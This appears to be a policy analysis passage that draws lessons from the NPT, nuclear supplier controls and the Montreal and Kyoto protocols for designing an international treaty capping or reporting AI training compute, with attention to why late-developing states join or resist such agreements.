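A country that never wanted nuclear weapons can join the NPT without changing its plans. Another might want them but join because allies press it or offer reactors. A third might join under one government, then stay under later leaders who regret joining but think expelling the inspectors would attract too much attention. The membership list shows all three as willing members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that governments have good reason to hide which of these describes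 them, so researchers cannot simply compare members with non-members and credit the treaty with the difference.

Researchers call this problem selection. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In a 2016 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify, then matching members in a given year with very similar non-members. Among these matched cases, the estimated annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If those annual chances stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 11% for members and 50% for non-members.

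The matching can account only for observable factors that make a country want a bomb. A government that secretly intends never to build one may look the same in the data as an undecided one. CSIS reports that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that membership restrained some countries, but not that every member gave something up.

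A compute treaty could have the same selection problem. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP and 150 countries joined. Most of them would have had no plans for runs near that size, so their signatures would not show whether a country with such plans would accept the limit.

### The states that were near the line

A fairer test therefore leaves out countries that never considered a bomb. Potter cites a count by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt of 36 states that have engaged in some nuclear weapons activity since 1945. Excluding the five recognised nuclear powers leaves 31. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea left, so about 27 of the 31, or nearly nine in ten, joined and stayed.

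In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told American officials that his country could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily", according to Verdier. He did not want to, but said the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Sweden ratified the treaty in 1970. Its unequal terms mattered less to Sweden than the assurance that neighbouring states would accept the same ban.

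The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them, but this inequality did not keep most capable states out permanently. The few permanent refusals came from states with dangerous neighbours, and among them only India has made the inequality central to its case. Pakistan has mostly tied its position to India's. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it has little reason to argue publicly about who may keep them.

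The figure of nine in ten overstates the treaty's success, however, because it leaves out how long states took to join. Argentina took 26 years and Brazil 30. If two countries with large AI programmes stayed outside a compute treaty for that long, it might be useless to its members well before they joined. Even a five-year delay could span several generations of models.

### Where compute differs

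Nuclear treaties can separate bombs from electricity reasonably well. A country that signs the NPT gives up nuclear weapons but keeps its reactors, hospital isotopes and research. Compute can't be divided this way, because the same cluster can train a model for translation or for cyberattacks, and the general abilities that make a large model dangerous also make it commercially valuable. A training cap therefore limits civilian development directly, the kind of restriction that Trivedi called "atomic apartheid" and said countries would not tolerate. Drafters can exempt medical or climate models, but a government that wants a general-purpose national model gains little from such exemptions.

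Far more states want compute than ever wanted a bomb. In Verdier's terms, *z* was close to zero for most countries in 1968. For AI, *z* would have to include economic growth, public services and military uses, and it is well above zero for nearly every country. The cost *c* of reaching a fixed number of FLOP also falls as chips get cheaper, so the group near the line grows each year. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, this growth is a serious problem because two leading powers can pressure a few reluctant states but not dozens.

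Countries also benefit less from each other's restraint on AI than on nuclear weapons. Sweden gained from West Germany's promise not to build a bomb, and Argentina from Brazil's. Few governments today fear a neighbour's training run in the same way. They may fear a disaster caused by advanced AI, but a country could get most of the protection of a treaty that prevented one without joining. Drafters who deny chips to non-members are partly trying to remove that advantage.

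A compute treaty would be easier for late developers to accept than the NPT. The NPT permanently bars them from a status that five states hold, whereas a high compute cap would bind the leaders first, and members could agree to raise it. A compute treaty could also require only reporting above a threshold, without forbidding anything. The nuclear record is therefore most worrying for a cap set below the amount of compute the leaders have already used. India refused that kind of limit in 1968 and 1996, and it is also one of the late-developing states most likely to have the chips to exceed a low compute cap.

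## What did non-nuclear states object to after they had joined?

Since joining the NPT, non-nuclear states have mainly complained that the five weapon states have kept their arsenals and that the countries selling nuclear technology have kept adding conditions to their sales. The second complaint is closer to the compute problem, because a few states also control the supply of advanced chips and can change the terms of sale without a vote by the buyers. Few members have left the treaty over either complaint, but some have refused to accept any further duties.

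### How the suppliers set their terms

India built the device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to agree on common terms of sale. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group gives its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

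Documents in the Wilson Center archive record two early disputes. In the first, West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, the two routes to bomb material, and American officials thought the safeguards were too loose. The second was over Canada's wish that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear plants. France, which was still outside the NPT, objected, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had promised the French that the group would decide only by consensus.

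The 1978 guidelines therefore fell short of what Canada wanted. A buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods in a nuclear explosive, to accept IAEA safeguards on them, to protect them from theft and to ask before passing on sensitive items. Sellers were supposed to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

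Non-nuclear NPT members had to open all their nuclear material to inspectors, while under these terms a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor, let inspectors into it and keep them out of the plant next door. In 1990 a committee of members at the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference recommended the condition that hurt outsiders most, which was that suppliers sell only to non-nuclear states that accepted "full-scope" safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The suppliers agreed in Warsaw in 1992, and the members' conference endorsed the policy in 1995.

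The suppliers adopted other controls in Warsaw that NPT members liked less. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had learned that Iraq, an NPT member, was secretly working on a bomb and had bought ordinary industrial equipment for it. The suppliers responded with a list of "dual-use" goods, which covered 67 categories according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In 1994 they agreed that a seller should refuse any transfer it thought might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer had joined the right treaties. From then on, NPT membership was necessary for most nuclear trade but did not guarantee it.

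The most serious dispute was over enrichment. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the suppliers to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This would have applied a cut-off like the treaty's 1967 date to a civilian technology, and several suppliers opposed it. Under the guidelines at the time (IAEA, 2003), suppliers were only expected to exercise restraint in exporting this equipment.

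In 2011 the group agreed on a list of criteria instead. Under the published text (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2012), a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must be an NPT member in full compliance with the treaty, have no unresolved finding of a safeguards breach, and have an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil and Argentina had no such protocol, so the suppliers agreed to accept a regional inspection system for the time being. They also discouraged sellers from sharing the know-how to copy a plant. A buyer might therefore run an enrichment plant without being able to build another, much as Brazil can run AI chips that it can't make.

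| Country | NPT member? | What inspectors can check | Can it buy a power reactor? | Can it buy an enrichment plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Yes | All declared nuclear material | Yes, and Russia is building four | No, unless it accepts an Additional Protocol |
| Brazil | Yes | All declared nuclear material, with a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency | Yes | Possibly, because of the regional exception |
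| India | No | Civilian plants only | Yes, since 2008 | No |

### What Article IV promises

Members who object to these rules cite the "inalienable right" in Article IV and its promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. On 4 May 2026 Indonesia spoke at the Review Conference for the NPT members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. The movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) claims a right to the full fuel cycle, including enrichment, and objects to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". The members also worry that rules for small modular reactors, a new type of power plant, could set new conditions for developing countries.

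Non-nuclear states objected partly to procedure. Members had negotiated the treaty's inspections, but a smaller group then decided that a country could pass them and still be refused equipment. In *Safeguards* (2025), the Non-Aligned Movement asks governments to lift all restrictions on nuclear trade with members that have full-scope safeguards. It also sees a double standard in inspections and wants the five weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards too.

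Goodman (2026), who spent 30 years at the US State Department, makes the suppliers' case in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. During the negotiations of the 1960s, several countries proposed amendments that would have created a right to fuel-cycle technology and an obligation to supply fuel, but the drafters rejected them. American negotiators said openly that the promise of exchange would not override export laws, but they also told other governments that the treaty would allow enrichment under safeguards. By this account, a member may enrich uranium but cannot insist that anyone help it.

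Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, agrees that the text neither grants nor forbids enrichment, but gives more weight to the word "inalienable". Iran is the hardest case for both readings. It claims the right to enrich, citing the final documents of earlier Review Conferences. By 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, although the 2015 nuclear deal had limited enrichment to 3.67%. Goodman argues that Iran lost the presumption of peaceful use when inspectors confirmed undeclared nuclear work in 2003. Pandey sees the later enrichment partly as a protest and a bargaining tactic after the United States abandoned the deal.

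The suppliers also deny that the controls do much harm. In the history that the IAEA circulated, they say that they have refused listed items to few NPT members, and that nearly all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Goodman finds little evidence that the controls have infringed members' rights. Refusals are an imperfect measure of harm, though, because a government that expects a refusal may never place the order, and the suppliers publish no count of such cases.

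The dispute no longer divides rich countries neatly from poor ones. Argentina, once one of the NPT's sharpest critics, chaired the suppliers' group in 2025–26, and Brazil hosted its 2024 meeting. Both joined the group in the 1990s, after building their own enrichment plants. The group also points out that most of its members import nuclear goods on the same terms as everyone else.

### Does technical help buy loyalty?

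Suppliers and donors can cite growing technical aid as proof that they have kept the Article IV promise. Goodman reports that the IAEA spent $2.5 million on this aid in 1968 and $156 million in 2024, an increase about 50% larger than growth in prices, population and IAEA membership can explain. The aid pays for work such as cancer treatment and the use of sterile insects to control disease. Donors have given extra money for projects in NPT countries as a visible reward for joining.

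The help the treaty promises is a weak reason to join, because a country can get much of it without joining. The IAEA is older than the NPT and assists its members, including Pakistan, which never signed the treaty.

Technical help can also make it easier to build a bomb. In a 2014 article, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Help with medicine or farming differs because it teaches few of the skills a weapons programme needs. In 2009, Matthew Fuhrmann had similarly linked civilian nuclear agreements between governments to a higher chance of starting a weapons programme, especially in countries facing military threats.

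These studies also have a selection problem. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the help may result from its plans. Most countries that took civilian help never tried to build a weapon, and Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to one, partly because they make secret work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. The findings still justify some of the suppliers' caution about enrichment, but little of it about hospital equipment.

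### Voluntary inspections that became a test

Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that inspectors could check everything a country declared and still miss what it hid. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close that gap. The NPT does not require states to accept one, but those that do must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places, often at a day's notice.

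The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025, including 138 that also had full-scope safeguards. A year later, the number with both had reached 140, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that another 47 states had full-scope safeguards but no protocol at the end of 2024. Many of these have little or no nuclear industry, so most of the 47 are not evidence of resentment. The relevant refusals are those by states with nuclear activities to inspect.

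The Non-Aligned members object to making the Additional Protocol mandatory, insisting that voluntary undertakings "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil also opposes making the protocol the standard, while South Africa, which has had one since 2002, wants all states to adopt it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT, so it may have had more to gain from proving it had nothing left to hide. The European Union (2026) also wants every state to have a protocol and calls the protocols "indispensable".

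In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil ruled out any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, which was their side of the original bargain. Brazilian officials also argue that the country already accepts two sets of inspectors, from the IAEA and from its joint agency with Argentina. Brazil has a practical interest in refusing new restrictions too, because its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine and runs much of the enrichment research.

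Egypt objects that Israel has stayed outside the NPT. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, and in 1995 it accepted the treaty's indefinite extension after the conference adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2013 it walked out of a preparatory meeting over the lack of progress toward that goal, but remained a member. Egyptian officials say their country should not take on more duties until Israel joins, and Egypt has refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention over the same grievance. Egypt can refuse an Additional Protocol and still get power reactors, because the supply rules allow Russia to build them without one.

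### Behind the panels at Resende

Brazil clashed with inspectors even over the basic safeguards it had already accepted. Its plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, enriches uranium for power stations in centrifuges that the navy developed. In 2004, before the plant began operating, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges and refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of them. Officials said they were protecting an original and unusually efficient design from industrial spies. Some outside analysts suspected the panels hid technology copied from Europe, or wondered whether Brazil was testing how much it could conceal.

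Inspectors can learn a good deal about an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge. They weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out and measure its content of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.711% of it. Suppose a plant makes fuel at 4% and leaves waste at 0.3%. From a quantity *F* of natural uranium it should produce

*P* = *F* × (0.711 − 0.3) / (4 − 0.3)

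A tonne should therefore yield about 111 kilograms of fuel and 889 kilograms of waste. If the operator secretly removed 20 kilograms of the fuel, 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 would be missing from the accounts.

This check fails if the operator brings in undeclared uranium and enriches it between visits. Inspectors then need to know how much uranium the centrifuges can process and whether someone has rearranged the pipes to reach a higher enrichment. They could estimate this capacity from the speed and size of the centrifuges, which Brazil wanted to hide.

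In November 2004 Brazil and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on a compromise. Inspectors would see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. The plant opened in 2006. It still makes only part of the fuel for Brazil's two power reactors, and nobody has found that it made anything else.

Brazil stayed in the treaty and won narrower inspections. Its stated worry was that foreigners might learn how its technology worked, and countries with national AI programmes could share it. Inspectors of a compute treaty might be able to do much of their job by counting chips and the hours they ran, but the strictest draft treaty would also give the United States and China access to developers' code and data. Brazil or India might well accept the chip counts and refuse access to code and data. The Non-Aligned members already complain of "undesirable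 incidents of leaks" from the IAEA, which guards its information far more closely than the draft AI body would.

### The exception for India

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full-scope safeguards, after the United States asked it to allow civilian nuclear trade with India. The NPT's members had stated at their 1995 conference that buyers should also be legally bound not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India had made no such commitment.

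In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol for them, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Under its plan, however, eight of its 22 power reactors would stay outside inspections, and it did not promise to give up its weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had pressed for tougher terms, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. The final statement only provided for the suppliers to meet and consult.

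Defenders of the exemption argued that India had never passed on weapons technology, that it would keep its weapons whatever the suppliers did, and that inspecting most of its reactors was better than inspecting a few. Critics replied that importing uranium for civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The simpler problem for members was that India had kept its weapons and still got the trade that they had given up weapons to obtain. In Verdier's terms, the suppliers had raised *d*, the penalty for staying out, in 1992, and then cut it for the largest country that had stayed out. This explains the misgivings that diplomats from newer member states voiced privately to Potter.

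The Non-Aligned members still object. They want governments to enforce a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty whose facilities are not under safeguards, "without exception or further delay". India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement but has no part in these statements, because the group that issues them includes only NPT members. The Non-Aligned members don't oppose export controls as such, but they want suppliers to be generous to treaty members and strict with outsiders, and they complain that suppliers have sometimes done the reverse.

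The 2011 criteria bar India from receiving enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it has not become a member of the suppliers' group because it is outside the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). But India still has its exemption. Since that exemption was granted, China has built more reactors for Pakistan, which China says an earlier agreement covers.

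### Leaving the treaty, or just blocking it

North Korea is the only member that has left. It joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors, which never arrived. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 during a dispute over inspections, but suspended it a day before the three-month notice ran out. In a 1994 deal with Washington, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium.

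North Korea then removed the safeguards equipment from its reactor and its reprocessing plant. The Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (2003) warned that the country could separate weapons-grade plutonium within perhaps a few months. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. It blamed American threats and accused the IAEA of serving Washington. Its exit, like the older refusals of states with dangerous neighbours, had more to do with security, and with promises others had broken, than with the treaty's two classes of members.

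Iran could become the second state to leave the treaty. The United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and launched another war against it in February 2026. Pandey recounts that Iranian media then reported a bill to withdraw. Iran still attended the Review Conference, which opened in New York on 27 April, and spent four weeks arguing over the text.

The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the last draft when he saw that consensus was impossible. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a line stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had cut an earlier passage condemning the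 attacks on its facilities.

Other members were unhappy for different reasons. The five weapon states, though they agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists a pledge of no first use and criticism of growing arsenals among the passages dropped from the drafts. Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and three other countries said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the weapon states. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that even many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the diluted text.

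Supplier controls explain only part of this record. Developing members complain about them most often, and the Indian exemption did real damage because it rewarded a country for staying out. But the three conferences failed over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, while Brazil and Egypt refused the Additional Protocol over disarmament and Israel. Across these cases, resentful members seldom left, but they refused to do more while keeping the benefits of membership.

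The NPT could function despite this because its central rule has never needed to change. A compute treaty would have to lower its thresholds as algorithms improved, so it would repeatedly need its members' consent, or at least their cooperation. If latecomers joined despite their grievances and then resisted each reduction, the threshold might become useless within a few years even if no country left.

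## What has brought late-developing states into agreements that limit a technology?

China and India joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, after richer countries offered them money and better terms on technology and threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They joined after the limits had become stricter, so the limits alone can't have kept them away. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change set no binding targets for developing countries, which made it easy for them to join but gave the United States a reason to stay out.

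### Ten years' grace under a ceiling

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the layer of the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to freeze their use and then halve it by the end of the twentieth century. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of CFCs.

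The original text of Article 5, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* reproduces, let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year delay every cut by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs". During the delay, its annual use could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person. Its later cuts would start from its average use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Negotiators weighted each chemical in these totals by the damage it does to ozone.

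The treaty therefore set a ceiling for developing countries, but a high one. China, with about 1.1 billion people, and India, with 850 million, could together have used some 585,000 weighted tonnes a year. The whole world used 1.16 million in 1986, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*. India was far below its limit. In 1997 it still made less than 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*.

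Both governments stayed out anyway. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India four, and both expected demand to grow. They wanted the industrialised countries to pay all the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Indian officials also thought the countries that had caused the damage should repair it, and feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes India could not make. Critics in India called this "green imperialism". A spokesman for China's environment agency admitted that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals.

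More than twenty other developing countries that qualified for the delay, including Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, had joined by mid-1990 or were about to, before any fund existed. As with the NPT, the countries with the most industry at stake took longest to join.

### London, June 1990

The Montreal Protocol's members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 to tighten the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a complaint from one developing country's delegate about having to turn investors away because of the CFC quota on national industries. Of the objections to the treaty in that report, this is the closest to a finance minister's fear of a compute cap.

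The members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover "all agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying, such as converting a factory, retraining its workers or paying for patents. Industrialised countries would contribute according to their share of the UN budget, with the American share capped at 25%. The schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* comes to $160 million for 1991 to 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that donors would give more, for a possible total of $240 million, if the remaining large countries joined. India had wanted $1 billion, according to The Hindu.

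Members also promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes to developing countries on fair and favourable terms. India had wanted more, but private companies held the patents and governments could not simply hand them over. If a developing country had done what it could but still missed its targets because money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the other members. Nobody could then begin proceedings against it until the members had met and considered the matter.

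Developing countries also gained substantial control over the money. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, and if consensus fails, a decision needs a majority of both the developing-country members and the other members.

At the same meeting the limits became much stricter. Industrialised countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and developing countries ten years later. The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person did not change. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the meeting that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new one met many of their concerns and she would recommend it. China's delegate also promised to recommend joining. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

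The ozone case is therefore close to the strongest possible evidence of deterrence, because India gave the terms as its reason for refusing and joined once they improved. But the improvements concerned who would pay and who would control the substitutes. If India had mainly wanted freedom to use more CFCs, the London text should have made it less willing to join.

The bargain worked. By December 2026 the Multilateral Fund had given $4.3 billion in grants to 10,198 projects in 144 developing countries. All of them have phased out CFCs, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Dialogue Earth reports that Chinese companies received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total at the time. India did less well at first. Development Alternatives, an Indian group, estimated in 1997 that the country's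 programme would cost $1.6 billion. The fund had by then approved about $24 million for it.

### Why ozone was easier

Trade restrictions also put pressure on states to join. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. Bans on products such as refrigerators, which China wanted to export, could follow. Pfluger thinks the payments mattered most to both governments and that the threat of sanctions helped to overcome India's reluctance. Since the payments and the threat of sanctions came together, it is hard to say which would have worked alone.

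Switching also cost little compared with what countries stood to lose. DuPont and other manufacturers complained that alternatives were unrealistic, then developed them within a few years. Refrigerator owners didn't care which coolant was inside. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had settled most of the scientific dispute. Because every country would eventually stop using the chemicals, nobody had to negotiate permanent national shares. Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy the result without these advantages.

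A compute treaty would lack most of what has brought late-developing states into other agreements that limit a technology. The closest equivalent to a substitute coolant is another country's AI model, which a government could use instead of training its own. That may be cheap, but it raises India's worry about chemicals that only foreigners could make, and more seriously, since a supplier can switch off access to a model overnight. A compute cap would also leave countries arguing indefinitely about how much compute each may have.

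Very few countries can make advanced AI chips, whereas China and India could make their own CFCs when the ozone agreement was negotiated. A threat to stop supplying non-members would therefore put more pressure on states to join an AI agreement than it did in the ozone case, at least until buyers found enough chips elsewhere.

### Kyoto and the leader who stayed out

The 1992 UN climate convention divided its members into developed countries and 129 developing ones, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea. In Berlin in 1995, the members agreed that the next treaty would add no new commitments for the developing countries.

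On 25 July 1997, before the climate negotiators had finished, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997). The resolution opposed any climate treaty that limited developed countries' emissions without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of developed countries as early as 2015, and feared losing jobs and trade to countries without limits.

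The Senate resolution was not binding, but a US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of senators. President Clinton promised in October that the United States would accept no binding obligations unless key developing countries participated meaningfully, according to a resolution of the Wisconsin Legislature. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set no binding targets for those countries. The United States signed it, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. China and India joined with little difficulty, since membership did not limit their emissions.

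The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* blames the Kyoto Protocol's failure in Washington on its exemption for developing countries. The Senate's 1997 vote for the resolution supports that view, but the foundation was arguing against a new climate treaty, and the exemption can't be the whole explanation. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83 to 0, although it let developing countries start ten years late. Read literally, the 1997 resolution would have ruled out that delay too. Replacing a few chemicals was cheap, and American companies hoped to sell the substitutes, while cutting coal and oil use was expensive, and unequal terms made the expense harder to defend.

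A reporting threshold places little burden on the leading states, so American senators might well accept an exemption for latecomers. They would be far less likely to accept exempting latecomers from a cap set below the compute used to train today's largest models. If American companies had to stop training while a data centre in Abu Dhabi could continue, senators would have much the same objection as in the 1997 resolution.

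Ozone negotiators later reached a compromise in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limited hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India and the Gulf states got until 2028. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 but also called for China to lose its status as a developing country under the treaty.

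### Starting later

A compute treaty could copy Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol by letting latecomers train above the cap for some years after the leaders had stopped. This would address the complaint that a cap preserves the leaders' advantage. A written schedule might also satisfy senators better than an open-ended exemption.

The delay could create a haven for risky training. Pfluger reports that even with the ceiling, projected growth in use by China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level. That harm built up slowly, but a single training run might produce a dangerous model. India's planned supercomputer could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 36 days, so under a cap at that level, a one-year delay would let it train a model with ten times the permitted compute. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three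 to six each year, then by the end of a two-year delay a country could train freely with methods 9 to 36 times as efficient as those the leaders had when they stopped. These risks rule out a ten-year delay.

Drafters could reduce the risk by capping use during the delay, as Article 5 does. They should not copy its rule that later cuts start from a country's use at the end of the delay. That rule gives countries a reason to use as much as they can before then, and in a compute treaty it would encourage latecomers to stockpile chips.

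They would also have to decide who counts as a latecomer. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did not get the ozone delay, and the London schedule listed their contributions to the fund as $69,041 and $119,253 a year. A similar test for compute would again separate the Emirates from India. In late 2025, Microsoft's licensed stock in the Emirates gave the country roughly 90 times as much compute per person as India's public programme would have even if all 38,000 of the programme's chips were H100s. Compute per person is a fair measure of need, but it measures danger poorly because a large country could pass the test and still have enough chips for a very large model.

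The Global Digital Justice Forum and Costa Rica's co-chair in Geneva both called for terms of this kind, but neither specified dates or amounts of compute. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets the same deadline for every country.

### Following the frontier

Regulators could instead set the threshold at a share of the largest training run to date. If that run used 10^27 FLOP and the share were a tenth, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP. With leading runs growing fourfold a year, it would rise to 4 × 10^26 a year later. A country whose runs were a hundredth the size of the leaders' would stay below the threshold unless it began to catch up.

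Sara Hooker's proposal to cover only the top few percent of models works in much the same way, and Belfield expects regulators to raise their thresholds over time so that they apply to only a few frontier models. The drawback is that unregulated models grow more capable every year. If the threshold rises fourfold in a year while algorithms become six times as efficient, a developer just below the threshold can use 24 times as much effective compute as the year before.

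Indexing a threshold to the largest training run suits reporting and licensing rules, which let the leaders keep increasing the size of their runs. It does not help with a cap, because once the leaders have to stop at a fixed number of FLOP, the largest run stops growing and so does the threshold.

### Paying in chips or computing time

Belfield's plan to supply chips to countries that regulate AI is the clearest AI version of the ozone bargain. Others have proposed parts of that bargain without a treaty. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) recommends a Compute Development Fund for poorer countries, which would hold a reserve of AI chips as collateral for further investment. It separately suggests that advanced countries offer access to public computers in return for responsible practices.

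Fabro Steibel, who runs the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, has called for a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that pools countries' money to buy vaccines. He said at a UN internet forum in June 2025 that one group would handle the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would distribute the purchases. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) also gives his estimate that Brazil has 0.2% of the world's computing power.

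Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that offering supervised access is safer than only restricting access, because restriction alone drives activity out of sight, into smuggling or to cloud providers with weaker rules. In one American case, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants chips that can prove what they are running and an international body with a role like the IAEA's. The argument is about open models and does not show that people would choose supervised access if they could get chips without it.

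Giving away chips carries the same risk as nuclear aid that includes fuel-cycle technology, since the recipient can use them for dangerous purposes. Lending time on a monitored cluster is safer because the host can stop a suspicious run. But the host can also stop any other run, so a government that wants independence may value borrowed time much less than its own chips.

It would also be hard to decide how much to pay. An accountant can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody knows what a country loses by not training a frontier model, and its government would have every reason to claim a large loss.

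Latecomers also cannot count on donors to keep paying. Before the ozone treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, their experts estimated that the fund needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that the members agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion. A compute treaty could include the London safeguard and suspend enforcement against a latecomer whose chips or computing time had not arrived, but the latecomer could then use a late delivery as an excuse for breaking the cap.

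### What compute-sharing schemes have delivered

By 2026 governments had shared very little compute through international schemes. Most of latecomers' compute comes from their own budgets, commercial purchases or deals with a single partner.

| Scheme | Money | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's national programme | $1.3 billion, including other AI projects | About 38,000 by the end of 2025 | Running, for users in India |
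| G42 and Cerebras supercomputer in India | Paid by the Emirates | 8 exaflops, or about 8,000 H100s | Announced February 2026 |
| "Equal compute network", Canada and the United Kingdom | $10 million | No number announced with the pledge | Pledged by June 2025 |
| African AI fund | $60 billion sought | None | Proposed April 2025 |
| "Gavi for AI" and "CERN for AI" | None | None | Proposals |

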